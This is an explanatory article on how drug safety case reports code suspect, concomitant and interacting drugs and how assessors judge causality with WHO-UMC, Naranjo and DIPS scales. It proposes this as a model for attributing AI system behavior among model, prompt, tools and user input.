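# Suspect, concomitant and interacting drugs in case reports as a model for attributing AI behavior

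## What does a drug report record, and what do its role codes mean?

Pharmacovigilance means monitoring medicines for harm, both in trials and after they reach the market. Its basic document is the individual case safety report (case report for short), a structured record of one patient, what went wrong, and which medicines were involved. Patients who suffer a side effect often take several medicines at once, so the report gives each medicine a role. The reporter may suspect that the medicine contributed, may only note that the patient was taking it, or may suspect that it acted together with something else.

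People who investigate misbehavior by AI systems also start from a list of possible causes. The model, its instructions, the software around it and the user's request can all contribute, and each could be given a role code like those in drug reports. Whether that would help depends first on what the drug codes mean, and their meanings are narrower than their names suggest.

### Who files a case report, and why

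Almost anyone can start a drug report. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) publishes data from its reports every quarter, and the accompanying notes, *"ASC_NTS.DOC" File for the Quarterly Data Extract* (2016), list occupation codes for physicians, pharmacists, other health professionals, consumers and lawyers. The primary reporter is whoever first reports the facts. The sender is the drug company or authority that then puts the facts into an electronic record, to which it may add its own assessment, and transmits it. In the United States, manufacturers must by law send such reports, some within 15 days and the rest periodically, while doctors and patients who write directly to FDA do so voluntarily.

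The format comes from the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), where regulators and the drug industry, originally those of Europe, Japan and the United States, agree on common technical rules. Its first standard for case reports, E2B, dates from 1997. ICH's (2013) guide to the third revision, E2B(R3), contains the role codes. The standard is still in use, and ICH (2026) published training slides on it in January 2026.

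A common format matters because many organizations exchange these records. Companies send them to regulators and to one another, regulators share them with other regulators, trial sponsors send them to ethics committees, and national authorities forward them to the World Health Organization's centre for drug monitoring. One report alone establishes very little. With many reports in one format, a regulator can look for a drug and a reaction that are repeatedly reported together, but even then the pattern is only a reason to investigate further. FDA publishes quarterly lists drawn from its reports on a page titled *New Safety Information or Potential Signals of Serious Risks*, and stresses that a drug's appearance on a list does not mean the agency has found that the drug causes the harm.

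A valid report requires little information. The European Medicines Agency's *ICH guideline E2B (R3) on electronic transmission of individual case safety reports* (2013), the European edition of the ICH guide, requires an identifiable patient, an identifiable reporter, an adverse event or outcome, and at least one suspect or interacting drug. The patient's initials, age or sex alone is enough to identify them, and the patient can also be the reporter. Senders can use the same format when there was no injury, such as for a medication error that hurt nobody, an overdose, or a drug taken during pregnancy.

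A fuller report has sections on the patient, the reactions, test results and the drugs, followed by a narrative in free text. The drug section has one block for each drug, with room for the dose, the dates, the reason for treatment and what the doctor did with the drug afterwards. Each block also has a mandatory one-digit field titled "Characterisation of Drug Role".

### The four codes

| Code | Name | When to use it |
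|---|---|---|
| 1 | Suspect | The patient took the drug, and the reporter suspects that it contributed to the reaction |
| 2 | Concomitant | The patient was taking the drug when the reaction appeared, and the reporter does not suspect it |
| 3 | Interacting | The reporter suspects that the drug contributed through its combination with another drug or substance |
| 4 | Drug not administered | The report lists the drug, but the patient did not receive it |

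"Contributed" is a deliberately weak word. A report can have several suspects, and coding one drug as suspect takes no suspicion away from another.

The role code records an opinion. ICH says it should be the role that the primary reporter stated or implied, and the sender supplies one only if the reporter's is missing. A company that receives a case from another organisation and has no new information about it may not change the medical content, apart from a list of exceptions. In the European Medicines Agency's text, the exceptions include the relatedness assessment (a separate judgment of how likely it is that a given drug caused a given reaction) and the sender's comments, but not the role. So a manufacturer that thinks the doctor is wrong to suspect its product can record its disagreement alongside the code, but may not change the code from 1 (suspect) to 2 (concomitant).

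In a blinded trial, nobody treating the patient knows whether the patient is on the real drug or a placebo. If a case from the trial is reported and someone later breaks the blind, the sender can end up listing placebo as a suspect drug, which shows how far the suspect code is from a finding of cause.

ICH formally requires every report to have at least one drug with code 1, 3 or 4, so a report in which every drug is coded 2 is invalid. This is reasonable, since a report without a suspicion would give a safety database nothing to look for, but it also puts pressure on the reporter. A doctor who has seen a bad reaction in a patient on six drugs, and has no idea which of them was responsible, still has to give at least one drug a code other than 2.

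Code 4 marks a drug that the patient never took. ICH intends it for two situations. The first is a clinical trial in which a volunteer signs the consent form but falls ill before the first dose, during screening or during the washout period, when participants come off their earlier medicines. The trial drug gets a 4, and the suspected cause goes in the narrative. The second is a mix-up. If the pharmacy hands over the wrong drug, the prescribed drug gets a 4, the drug the patient took gets a 1, and the sender records the error among the events.

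### Which drugs go on the list

A drug can be a suspect even if the patient stopped taking it well before the reaction appeared. ICH's example is a single dose of an antibiotic that a doctor suspects of causing diarrhoea a week later. A concomitant drug, however, must be in use when someone observes the reaction. If the patient stopped a drug earlier and nobody suspects it, the report lists it only if it is relevant, and then under past drug history in the patient section rather than in the drug section.

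The sender must still judge how to classify any drug that the patient stopped shortly before falling ill, considering its half-life (the time the body needs to clear half of it) and its known effects in that patient. Someone with failing kidneys, for example, may still have a lot of a drug in the blood well after the last tablet. Under the European Medicines Agency's text, the sender should treat the drug as a suspect if there is any doubt, and may explain a contested decision in the narrative.

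Drugs given to treat the reaction belong in the narrative, not the drug section. If the drug section included them, antihistamines and steroids would appear in many reports of rashes, and someone counting pairs of drugs and reactions might mistake the treatment for the cause. The narrative should also include therapies that the drug section cannot describe properly, such as radiotherapy and some dietary supplements, for which the report otherwise has only a yes-or-no flag.

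The list of concomitant drugs therefore contains only the medicines that the patient was using when the reaction appeared, that the reporter knew about, and that the reporter saw no reason to blame. It is not a full record of what the patient had ever taken or of what was in the patient's body at the time.

### The rules for interactions

If the reporter suspects that drugs interacted, each of those drugs gets a 3. For evaluation, ICH treats all interacting drugs as suspects, so an analyst who wants every report in which a certain drug was suspected should collect the reports that code it 3 as well as those that code it 1.

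Food and alcohol have no block in the drug section, so they cannot have a code. If a doctor thinks that a sedative and a few glasses of wine together put a patient in hospital, only the sedative gets a code, which is 3. The sender enters the kind of interaction (drug interaction, food interaction, alcohol interaction) in the reaction section, next to whatever happened to the patient. The terms in that section come from MedDRA, the standard medical dictionary for regulatory reports. A report can therefore be correct with only one drug coded 3, because it may have interacted with something other than a drug.

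A drug has only one role for the whole report, however many reactions the report lists. If a patient on two drugs has a rash and a seizure, and the doctor blames one drug for the rash and the other for the seizure, both drugs get code 1. The role codes alone don't show which drug is suspected of causing which reaction, though another part of the drug block does pair each drug with each reaction. The role codes also don't show which drugs interacted with each other, so four drugs with code 3 could be one four-way interaction or two separate pairs.

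### The American codes

FDA's public data use letters instead of numbers. The FDA notes of 2016 list four codes: PS for primary suspect, SS for secondary suspect, C for concomitant and I for interacting. FDA splits ICH's single suspect category in two, and the 2016 notes have no code for a drug that the patient did not receive. They also give no rule for choosing the primary suspect, so "secondary" does not necessarily mean "less likely".

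The same notes use an old report, which FDA received on December 31, 1997, to show how the files fit together. It lists Aricept, a treatment for Alzheimer's disease, as the suspect drug, and estrogens, Prozac and the thyroid drug Synthroid as concomitants. The patient took Aricept from April 1997 to June 13 and started again on June 20, and the data include both periods. The report gives no dates for the three concomitant drugs, so a reader can't check whether the patient was still taking them when the reaction appeared, which is what should decide whether a drug counts as concomitant.

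Counts from one quarter give an idea of how often reporters use each role. For July to September 2018, FDA (2018) counted 1,651,966 drug entries:

| Role | Entries | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Primary suspect | 420,912 | 25.48% |
| Secondary suspect | 432,495 | 26.18% |
| Concomitant | 788,579 | 47.74% |
| Interacting | 9,980 | 0.60% |

More than half of all the entries were coded as primary or secondary suspects, and about one in 165 as interacting. These figures are eight years old and cover a single quarter. They also don't show whether interactions are that rare or whether reporters miss most of them.

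The database behind these figures was called the FDA Adverse Event Reporting System (FAERS) until March 11, 2026, when FDA launched the Adverse Event Monitoring System (AEMS) and moved the FAERS data into it. According to CIDRAP's *FDA announces AEMS, new adverse-event database to replace VAERS*, the new platform also replaced the separate databases for vaccines and for animal drugs and foods. FDA still releases public data files, and posted those for January to March 2026 on April 28 under the new name. Its overview of AEMS still describes the drug reports as the FAERS database, with a structure that follows ICH's E2B standard.

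A change of format matters more for the codes than the change of name. FDA's *Electronic Submission of Postmarketing Individual Case Safety Reports* (2026), a notice from April, requires E2B(R3) from October 1, 2026 for reports on marketed drugs that companies send through the agency's electronic gateway. FDA accepted the previous version, E2B(R2), through September 30. Companies without the necessary software can type their reports into a web form instead. FDA's regional guide (2024) adds American instructions for several entries in the drug section, such as the product name and the application number, but none for the role. An E2B(R3) report sent through the gateway therefore has to take each drug's role from ICH's list of four.

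### One case, coded in full

An invented but ordinary patient has epilepsy and has taken valproic acid for two years. She has also taken levothyroxine for a decade to treat an underactive thyroid. A year ago she tried levetiracetam, another epilepsy drug, but stopped taking it. Her seizures are still not fully under control, so her doctor adds lamotrigine, also an epilepsy drug. Three weeks later she is in hospital with a severe rash. Hospital doctors stop the lamotrigine and give her a steroid for the rash.

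Severe rash is a well-known danger of lamotrigine. Valproic acid slows the body's breakdown of lamotrigine, so the same dose leaves more of it in the blood. Taking the two drugs together makes a severe rash more likely. The patient's doctor knows this and reports a suspected interaction.

| Drug | Where it goes | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Lamotrigine | Drug section | 3, interacting |
| Valproic acid | Drug section | 3, interacting |
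| Levothyroxine | Drug section | 2, concomitant |
| Levetiracetam | Past drug history, if relevant | No code |
| The steroid | Narrative | No code |

The reaction section lists the MedDRA term closest to the doctor's own description of the rash and a separate term for a drug interaction. The report meets the minimum because two drugs are coded 3 (interacting). In FDA's letter codes, the two epilepsy drugs would be I (interacting) and the thyroid drug would be C (concomitant).

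Of the two epilepsy drugs, valproic acid acted on lamotrigine, which built up in the blood and is the likelier direct cause of the rash. Both drugs nevertheless get the same code, so a reader with only the codes could not tell which drug acted on the other. The next doctor needs to know this, because a patient who has to stay on valproic acid can often still take lamotrigine, starting at a much lower dose and increasing it more slowly. The reporting doctor can explain the interaction in the narrative or comments, but free text is much harder than a code to search or count across a million reports. Anyone who follows ICH's rule and counts interacting drugs as suspects will also add this report to the count of rashes in which valproic acid is a suspect.

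The coding also depends heavily on what the doctor knew. A colleague who had never heard of the interaction might report the same patient with lamotrigine as a 1 and valproic acid as a 2. Another might suspect each drug separately and code both as 1. All three reports describe the same patient, drugs and rash, and all are correct under the rules because each accurately records its reporter's suspicion.

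### The parts of an AI system

An AI system also has parts that someone could list. A chatbot or AI agent is built on a base model, the network as it stands after its initial large-scale training on text and other data. Its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts, hold what it has learned. Fine-tuning is later training that changes those weights to shape the model's behavior, for instance so that it follows instructions and refuses dangerous requests. The system prompt contains standing instructions that a developer, or a business deploying the system, places before the user's input. The user input is whatever the user supplies, such as a typed question or an uploaded file. Tools are outside functions that the model can call, such as a browser, a code runner or an email account. The scaffold is the code that builds the model's prompts, runs it in a loop and connects it to the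 tools. In an online shop's support assistant, the system prompt might contain the refund policy, the user input would be a customer's complaint, and one tool might issue refunds. If the assistant refunds an order that never existed, an investigator would have to consider all of these parts.

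## How do assessors judge one drug, or a combination, in a single case?

A role code shows that somebody suspected a drug, but not how strongly or why. The case report records judgments about cause separately, in a grid that ICH calls the drug-reaction matrix.

### Several opinions on each drug and reaction

The matrix pairs each suspect drug with each reaction, and a pair can have any number of relatedness assessments. Each assessment has a source (who made the judgment), a method (how they reached it) and a result. According to ICH, all three are optional free text of up to 60 characters. There is no standard method or vocabulary, so one assessor may write "related" and another may enter a number.

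The ICH guide includes an invented patient with three reactions. The doctor gave an overall impression, or "global introspection", on two of them. The company assessed all three in two ways, with an algorithm (a fixed procedure for reaching a verdict) and with a Bayesian analysis, which produces a probability. The completed matrix from ICH looks like this:

| Reaction | Doctor, overall impression | Company, algorithm | Company, Bayesian analysis |
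|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Related | Possibly related | 0.76 |
| 2 | Not related | Possibly related | 0.48 |
| 3 | No assessment | Unlikely related | 0.22 |

The report now contains eight assessments, which nobody has to reconcile and which don't change the drug's role code. The doctor and the company disagree about reaction 2, and both opinions stay in the record. The company's own two methods don't correspond exactly either, since "possibly related" appears next to both 0.76 and 0.48.

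### Whether a company can overrule the doctor

The role code follows the primary reporter's stated or implied view. If a doctor contacts a company unprompted about a patient's reaction to its drug, the contact itself counts as an implied suspicion, even if the doctor never mentions cause. That suspicion is enough to make the case reportable, but it is not an assessment, so ICH tells the company to leave the matrix blank unless local rules require an entry.

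The person who first reported the facts remains the primary source each time a company or authority passes the case on, according to the European Medicines Agency's *ICH guideline E2B (R3)* (2017), a set of questions and answers on the report format.

ICH's current rules on reporting after a drug reaches the market are in the European Medicines Agency's *ICH E2D(R1) Guideline on post-approval safety data* (2025), which took effect in the EU on March 18, 2026. They require a company to keep the reporter's own description of the event, avoid inferences, and clearly label its evaluations as its own, but they don't explicitly forbid it to downgrade the reporter's suspicion.

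More importantly, a company can't cancel a doctor's suspicion by disagreeing with it. An unprompted report already counts as a suspicion. Reports that a company collects through a study or a patient support program need a causality assessment, and they qualify if either the reporter or the company sees at least a reasonable possibility that the drug was responsible. So the company can add a case that the doctor would have left out, as with reaction 2 in the table.

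In *Medical Evaluation and Brighton Case Definitions*, a set of training slides for vaccine manufacturers, Hartmann (2021) says that for regulatory reporting, a company may generally upgrade a causality assessment but not downgrade it. If the reporter gave no opinion, the company should presume that the event is related.

The EU's rules on good pharmacovigilance practice are similar. Under Module VI, when a doctor explicitly states that the drug was not the cause, the case is excluded from reporting only if the company or authority receiving it agrees. The European Medicines Agency planned to start revising Module VI in 2026 to incorporate the new guideline, E2D(R1), which it wants companies to follow in the meantime.

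### Timing, dechallenge and rechallenge

Assessors mostly consider when the reaction began, what else could have caused it, whether it went away when the patient stopped the drug (dechallenge), and whether it came back when the patient took the drug again (rechallenge).

The format has coded fields for most of this. The matrix has fields for the time from the first dose and from the last dose to the reaction. Each drug block has a field for the action taken, with codes for stopping the drug, lowering or raising the dose, or leaving it unchanged. ICH treats the "drug withdrawn" code and the outcome of the reaction together as the record of the dechallenge. Rechallenge has its own field in the matrix. Other possible causes have no dedicated field, so an assessor has to look for them in the medical history, the test results, the list of other drugs and the narrative.

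The European Medicines Agency's 2017 questions and answers include a worked example. A patient starts an invented drug, QuitSmoking, on January 1 and increases the dose in steps from 0.5 mg a day to 1 mg twice a day. Nightmares begin on January 29. The patient stops the drug and the nightmares end, so the report lists the action as "drug withdrawn" and the outcome as "recovered". The patient restarts the drug on February 13 and the nightmares return. In the follow-up report, the rechallenge code shows that the reaction recurred, and the outcome changes to "unknown" because nobody has reported how the second episode ended.

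With that last change, the codes no longer show directly that the patient recovered after stopping the drug, because the outcome field holds only the latest observation. A reader has to infer the recovery from the recurrence or find it in the narrative. The action field also allows only one entry per drug and has no date of its own.

The second episode doesn't need to have the same medical term as the first. If a patient had a "liver disorder" and then a raised liver enzyme after restarting the drug, the assessor must judge whether the two are the same problem.

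Dechallenge is fairly weak evidence by itself. Many reactions clear up anyway, and doctors often stop several drugs at once or treat the reaction at the same time. The epilepsy patient with the severe rash, for instance, stopped lamotrigine and started a steroid in the same hospital stay, so if the rash cleared, either change could explain it. A positive rechallenge is stronger evidence because a coincidence would have to happen twice. But no responsible doctor would give this patient lamotrigine again just to find out whether it caused the rash, or repeat a suspected drug after most other dangerous reactions.

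### The WHO-UMC categories

Assessors have several ways to turn such evidence into a verdict. One widely used system comes from the World Health Organization and its monitoring centre in Uppsala, Sweden (hence WHO-UMC). The assessor picks whichever of six descriptions fits the case:

| Category | What the assessor must find |
|---|---|
| Certain | Plausible timing, no disease or other drug that explains the event, a plausible response to stopping the drug, a specific and recognized type of event, and a positive rechallenge if one is necessary |
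| Probable or likely | Reasonable timing, other causes unlikely, and a reasonable response to stopping the drug; no rechallenge needed |
| Possible | Reasonable timing, but a disease or another drug could also explain the event; information on stopping the drug may be missing |
| Unlikely | Timing that makes a link improbable, and other plausible explanations |
| Conditional or unclassified | More data are necessary, or someone is still examining them |
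| Unassessable | Too little information, or contradictory information, that nobody can supplement or check |

If a patient falls ill while taking six drugs, all six could be "possible" causes, and the word then does little to narrow down the cause. Its meaning also varies outside this system. ICH was asked whether a company should assume, when a health authority forwards a report, that the authority considers the link at least "possible". The European Medicines Agency answered that the word has no universally accepted definition, so companies and receivers must define their own methods.

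The last two categories are useful because an assessor who lacks information can say so instead of guessing.

### The Naranjo score

Claudio Naranjo and colleagues published a more mechanical method in 1981, the *Naranjo Adverse Drug Reaction Probability Scale*. The assessor answers ten questions and adds up the points, and an answer of "do not know" scores zero.

| | Question | Yes | No |
|---|---|---|---|
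| 1 | Are there earlier conclusive reports of this reaction? | +1 | 0 |
| 2 | Did the event appear after the patient took the drug? | +2 | −1 |
| 3 | Did it improve when the patient stopped the drug or received an antidote? | +1 | 0 |
| 4 | Did it return when the patient took the drug again? | +2 | −1 |
| 5 | Could something else have caused it without the drug? | −1 | +2 |
| 6 | Did it return when the patient took a placebo? | −1 | +1 |
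| 7 | Did a test find a toxic level of the drug in the blood or another fluid? | +1 | 0 |
| 8 | Was it worse at a higher dose or milder at a lower one? | +1 | 0 |
| 9 | Has the patient reacted similarly to this drug or a similar one before? | +1 | 0 |
| 10 | Does objective evidence confirm the event? | +1 | 0 |

A total of 9 or more makes the drug a "definite" cause, 5 to 8 "probable", 1 to 4 "possible", and 0 or less "doubtful".

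The QuitSmoking patient gets 2 points for timing, 1 for the dechallenge and 2 for the rechallenge. With everything else unknown, the total is 5, or "probable". But giving up nicotine can also disturb sleep, so two assessors with the same evidence about the drug may answer question 5 differently. An assessor who thinks that giving up nicotine alone could have caused the nightmares subtracts a point, which lowers the verdict to "possible", while one who rules this out adds 2 points, for a total of 7.

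Most reports score well below the top of the scale. Doctors outside trials don't give placebos to test a reaction, seldom measure drug levels, and avoid dangerous rechallenges. If questions 4, 6, 7, 8 and 9 are unanswered, the highest possible total is 7, so even a well-documented case with perfect timing can't be "definite".

### Scoring two drugs together

The Naranjo scale assesses one drug at a time. Horn, Hansten and Chan (2007), in *Proposal for a New Tool to Evaluate Drug Interaction Cases*, objected that several of its questions either do not apply to a pair of drugs or do not make clear which of the two they refer to.

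Suppose that the epilepsy patient's rash cleared after she stopped lamotrigine. Lamotrigine then scores 5, or "probable": 1 for earlier reports, 2 for timing, 1 for the dechallenge and 1 because doctors saw the rash. Valproic acid, which she kept taking, also gets 2 points for timing, although she had taken it for two years without a rash and the relevant date is when she first took the two together. It gets 1 point for the visible rash and loses 1 because lamotrigine could have caused the rash without it. Its total is 2, or "possible". The scoring therefore treats lamotrigine as evidence against valproic acid, even though the doctor suspected that the two drugs interacted, and neither total measures the effect of the combination.

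Horn and colleagues proposed the Drug Interaction Probability Scale (DIPS) as a replacement in such cases. They distinguish the object drug, which the interaction affects, from the precipitant drug, which causes it. In the epilepsy patient, lamotrigine is the object drug and valproic acid is the precipitant. Wong reproduces the DIPS form in *Pharmacoeconomics & Safe Medication Use*, and the last column below applies it to this patient.

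| | Question | Yes | No | Epilepsy patient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Are there earlier credible reports of this interaction in people? | +1 | −1 | +1 |
| 2 | Does it fit the known interactive properties of the precipitant? | +1 | −1 | +1 |
| 3 | Does it fit those of the object drug? | +1 | −1 | +1 |
| 4 | Does the event fit the interaction's known or reasonable time course? | +1 | −1 | +1 |
| 5 | Did the interaction end when the patient stopped the precipitant and took the object drug as before? | +1 | −2 | Not tested |
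| 6 | Did it return when the patient restarted the precipitant, still on the object drug? | +2 | −1 | Not tested |
| 7 | Are there reasonable alternative causes? | −1 | +1 | −1 |
| 8 | Did the level of the object drug in the body fit the interaction? | +1 | 0 | Not measured |
| 9 | Did other objective evidence fit the effects on the object drug? | +1 | 0 | +1 |
| 10 | Was the interaction stronger at a higher dose of the precipitant, or weaker at a lower one? | +1 | −1 | Not tested |

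Her total is 4, which rates the interaction as "possible" (2 to 4). A score below 2 is "doubtful", 5 to 8 is "probable", and above 8 is "highly probable". An assessor who answered question 7 with "unknown" would get a total of 5 and rate the interaction "probable".

Questions 1 to 3 are about the two drugs in general rather than this patient, so a well-known interaction starts with 3 points and a newly discovered one may start with −1 or less. This is sensible for a doctor deciding what happened to a patient, but it makes the scale less suitable for finding interactions nobody has described before.

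Questions 5 and 6 do the most to distinguish an interaction from the effect of a single drug. If the patient stays on the same dose of the object drug and gets better after stopping the precipitant, the object drug alone is unlikely to explain the reaction. But doctors often have to stop the object drug to keep the patient safe. In the lamotrigine case, the patient's rash was severe, so her doctors had to stop lamotrigine, the object drug, which left both questions unanswered.

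Question 7, about alternative causes, is hard to answer well. In an earlier article on judging interaction cases, Horn and Hansten (2006) list possible alternatives: chronic diseases, changes in a disease, infections, other interacting drugs, diet, genetic differences and failure to take the medicine as prescribed. Sometimes the alternative is obvious, as when a doctor raises the dose of the object drug on the day the patient starts the precipitant. In the epilepsy case, the table has −1 because lamotrigine alone can cause a severe rash, especially when the starting dose is too high.

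The scale still assumes that one drug acts on the other. If two sedatives both slow a patient's breathing, neither is clearly the object or the precipitant, and a normal blood level of either drug would not be evidence against the interaction. Assessors can count a third interacting drug only as an alternative cause.

A DIPS result also has no natural place in the case report, because the matrix has no entry for a pair of drugs. A company could enter the same result under both drugs and give "DIPS" as the method, but only the free text would show that the result was a single judgment about the two drugs together.

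### Agreement between assessors

Naranjo and colleagues tested whether their scale made assessors more consistent. Two physicians and four pharmacists independently judged 63 suspected reactions without the scale, and pairs of assessors agreed on 38% to 63% of them. When the same people later judged the same cases with the scale, pairs agreed on 83% to 92% of them.

Some of that agreement would occur by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this, on a scale where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Kappa rose from 0.21–0.40 to 0.69–0.86.

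The gain in agreement is large, but the scale's designers ran the test. Agreement also doesn't establish accuracy, because six people who apply the same points to the same incomplete record will tend to reach the same total whether or not the drug caused the reaction.

### Automated assessment

The FDA received more than two million reports in 2025, far too many for experts to assess one by one. In *Multi-Agent Retrieval-Augmented Causality Assessment (MARCA) of Individual Case Safety Reports in Pharmacovigilance* (October 2026), Lopez, Boccia and Sessa tested whether language models could do much of this assessment.

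The study used 215 FDA reports from the first half of 2025, which contained 1,562 drug-reaction pairs. A junior assessor scored each pair on the Naranjo scale, a senior expert reviewed the scores, and the reconciled scores became the reference. Separately, four AI agents gathered evidence on each pair. One summarized up to three research articles, one checked the drug's label, one sorted reactions into signs that others can observe and symptoms that only the patient can feel, and one weighed the evidence in the case. The agents ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.2, which are no longer leading models.

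The junior assessor, not the agents, assigned the final scores after reading the agents' output. The study therefore measured a person working with AI. The same person had apparently helped produce the reference scores, which may have raised the agreement.

| | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Timing (question 2) | 96.8% | 0.491 |
| Other causes (question 5) | 85.4% | 0.269 |
| Objective evidence (question 10) | 96.8% | 0.922 |
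| Final category | 79.4% | 0.587 |

The 79.4% is less impressive than it looks, because someone who marked every pair "doubtful" would have agreed with the experts 55.5% of the time. The experts rated 867 pairs as doubtful, 685 as possible, 10 as probable and none as definite. One report also accounts for 371 of the pairs, almost a quarter of the sample.

The assessments disagreed most on question 5, about other causes. The MARCA score was lower than the experts' for 205 pairs and higher for 23, so the AI-assisted assessments allowed for another explanation more often. Lopez and colleagues point out that this doesn't show which side was right. The answer to this question can change the total by 3 points, which is enough to change the category.

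The study also tested showing a model similar cases that experts had already scored. In a subset of 60 pairs, this raised agreement on question 5 from 65.0% to 83.3%, and on question 10 from 18.3% to 100%. The original scores for these pairs had disagreed with the experts, which left unusual room to improve, and the example cases came from the same set of reports as the test. The saved files also don't confirm that the improved scores came from the original runs.

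Earlier attempts gave somewhat lower figures on different samples. Lopez and colleagues report that in one 2026 study, a biomedical model agreed with experts on the final category in 63.3% of cases. In another, researchers raised GPT-5.2's agreement from 45.0% to 72.0% by tuning its settings.

A stronger model might weigh alternative causes better, but it couldn't supply facts missing from the reports. The experts and MARCA both gave all 1,562 pairs zero on questions 4, 6, 7, 8 and 9, because the reports contained nothing that earned or lost a point on rechallenge, placebo, drug levels, dose or earlier reactions. With half the questions at zero, no pair could reach "definite". Only 16 pairs, about 1%, earned the point for improvement after the patient stopped the drug.

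Lopez and colleagues scored each drug separately, and the median report in their test had one drug. Their results therefore give almost no indication of how well AI would judge a suspected interaction.

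## How often do reporters recognize an interaction?

A reporter can use the interacting role only after suspecting that two drugs acted together. If nobody suspects this, the report looks the same as one in which the drugs didn't interact. Counting how often the role is used therefore can't reveal missed interactions. To find them, someone has to reassess the drug combinations in the reports, as researchers in Croatia and Italy have done.

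### Reports that experts judged again

Croatia's medicines agency received 2,076 reports of side effects from March 2005 to December 2008, and 1,209 of them listed more than one drug. In *Adverse drug reactions caused by drug-drug interactions reported to Croatian Agency* (2011), Mirošević Skvrce, Macolić Šarinić and colleagues ran the drugs in these reports through a program that lists known interactions, then checked the results against a second reference work and the medical literature. In 468 reports, at least one pair of drugs could in principle interact.

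A panel of five (a pharmacist, a clinical pharmacist, two physicians and a clinical pharmacologist) then compared each patient's reaction with the known effect of the interaction. For example, if two drugs together can cause bleeding, the panel counted an actual interaction when the patient bled, but the interaction remained a potential one if the patient had a rash instead. The panel used all the information in the report, contacted the reporter when it needed more, and reached a consensus on every case. It found actual interactions in 94 reports.

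The original reporters had recognized the interaction in 12 of the 94 reports, or 13%. In the other 82, they either had not made clear that both drugs were suspects or had not ticked the form's box for a reaction caused by an interaction. Mirošević Skvrce and colleagues don't say how many reports had each problem. That breakdown would be useful, because a doctor who suspects both drugs but forgets to tick the box has noticed much more than a doctor who suspects only one.

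Four of the 94 reports describe a serious rash from lamotrigine and valproic acid, the combination in the invented epilepsy case. Drugs that act on the nervous system were involved in about a third of the interactions, but reporters recognized only one interaction that involved a psychiatric drug. They were best at recognizing interactions with drugs that prevent blood clots.

Magro, Arzenton and colleagues (2021), in *Identifying and Characterizing Serious Adverse Drug Reactions Associated With Drug-Drug Interactions*, used a similar method on newer reports from Veneto, a region in northern Italy, but included only serious reactions. They found 381 reports from January 2015 to May 2020 in which the reaction matched a known interaction between two of the patient's drugs. Their figures also separate the reporters who suspected both drugs from those who went further and flagged an interaction:

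| What the reporter did | Reports | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Suspected both drugs and flagged them as interacting | 71 | 18.6% |
| Suspected both drugs but flagged no interaction | 36 | 9.4% |
| Did not suspect both drugs | 274 | 71.9% |

The 36 reports in the middle row are a limited problem, because a search for suspects will still find both drugs. The 274 reports in the last row are a bigger problem, because they list at least one of the two drugs only as a concomitant. A search for reports in which that drug was a suspect would miss them.

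The experts' verdicts are also open to dispute, because a reaction that matches a known interaction may still have come from one drug alone. Two of the Croatian patients died. One was a 69-year-old woman with a perforated stomach and duodenum. The panel blamed the combined effect of indometacin, an anti-inflammatory painkiller, and amlodipine, a blood pressure drug. Indometacin can perforate a stomach by itself, so a doctor who suspected only indometacin might be right. The other, a 55-year-old man, died from the toxic effects of fluorouracil, a cancer drug that he took with leucovorin. Oncologists often combine these two because leucovorin makes fluorouracil more potent, and a doctor may not think of an intended effect as an interaction to report.

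Some of the 82 "missed" interactions may therefore not have been interactions. But both groups of researchers could find only interactions already in the reference works, so they will have missed any that were still unknown. I trust the broad result, that reporters recognize a minority of known interactions, more than the exact 13% or 19%.

### Pairs that could interact but may not have

Having software assign the interacting role to every drug pair in an interaction database would be easy but would produce a great many false alarms, as a study of German reports from January 2026 illustrates.

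*Analysis of drug-drug interactions between psychiatric drugs* (Dubrall, Christ and colleagues, 2026) started with 9,276 reports from 2017 to 2021 in EudraVigilance, the European Medicines Agency's database of side effects. Each report concerned an adult and listed an antidepressant, antipsychotic or mood stabilizer as a suspected or interacting drug. The researchers left out intentional overdoses and suicide attempts. Almost half of the reports listed only one drug. Using a German interaction database, the researchers found 1,811 reports that contained two psychiatric drugs that could interact with each other.

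Those reports included 587 pairs of drugs. The researchers assessed only the 90 pairs that appeared in more than ten reports, which left 1,342 reports to read by hand. They applied the WHO-UMC categories to the drug combination in each report and kept every case rated at least "possible". Only 206 reports (15.4%) met this low standard.

How often the assessors found an interaction depended heavily on the kind of reaction. They found an interaction in 20 (4.1%) of the 486 reports with a database warning about ventricular tachycardia, a dangerously fast heart rhythm. For warnings about toxic effects on the nerves and heart, mostly from combinations with lithium, the figure was 29%. Lamotrigine and valproic acid were again the pair most often found to have interacted, with 16 reports.

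In all three studies, most of the reports with a potential interaction did not contain a reaction that fitted it:

| Study | Reports with a potential interaction | Reports with a matching reaction | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mirošević Skvrce and colleagues, Croatia | 468 | 94 | 20% |
| Magro and colleagues, Veneto, serious reactions | 1,208 | 381 | 32% |
| Dubrall and colleagues, Germany, common psychiatric pairs | 1,342 | 206 | 15% |

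If software had coded every potentially interacting pair in the 1,342 German reports as interacting, reports without a supported interaction would have outnumbered reports with one by more than five to one. The result would also depend on the software. *Drug interactions in healthcare*, a thesis from Gothenburg, compared four interaction alert systems on 109 pairs of drugs and found that three of them classified between 41% and 82% of the pairs in the same way as the fourth. Also in the thesis, two specialist physicians reviewed 405 alerts for 274 older patients and thought that 35 of the alerts (9%) called for any action.

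An unconfirmed interaction may still have occurred, because reports often leave out drugs or the patient's medical history, and the German researchers did not take doses into account. These percentages also don't measure how dangerous the combinations are, because people who take the same two drugs without trouble never appear in the database. Magro and colleagues conclude that about a third of patients exposed to a potential interaction had a serious reaction to it, but this is true only among the serious reports they selected.

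The German study also gives no recognition rate to compare with the Croatian and Italian rates. Dubrall and colleagues group suspected and interacting drugs together and don't say how many of the 206 interactions the reporters had noticed.

### Specialist assessors in Switzerland and Austria

More expert help with the reports might improve recognition. *Cross-national disparities in drug interaction reporting and assessment between Switzerland and Austria* (Rainer, Martinez De la Torre and colleagues, August 2026) compared the two neighbors, which have about nine million people each and largely the same drugs on the market. Clinical pharmacology units assess the reports in Switzerland, while in Austria a federal office does so and doesn't have to involve clinical pharmacologists. Austria also abolished its sub-specialty in clinical pharmacology in 2015, and only one of its medical universities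 still has a department for it, while Switzerland has six.

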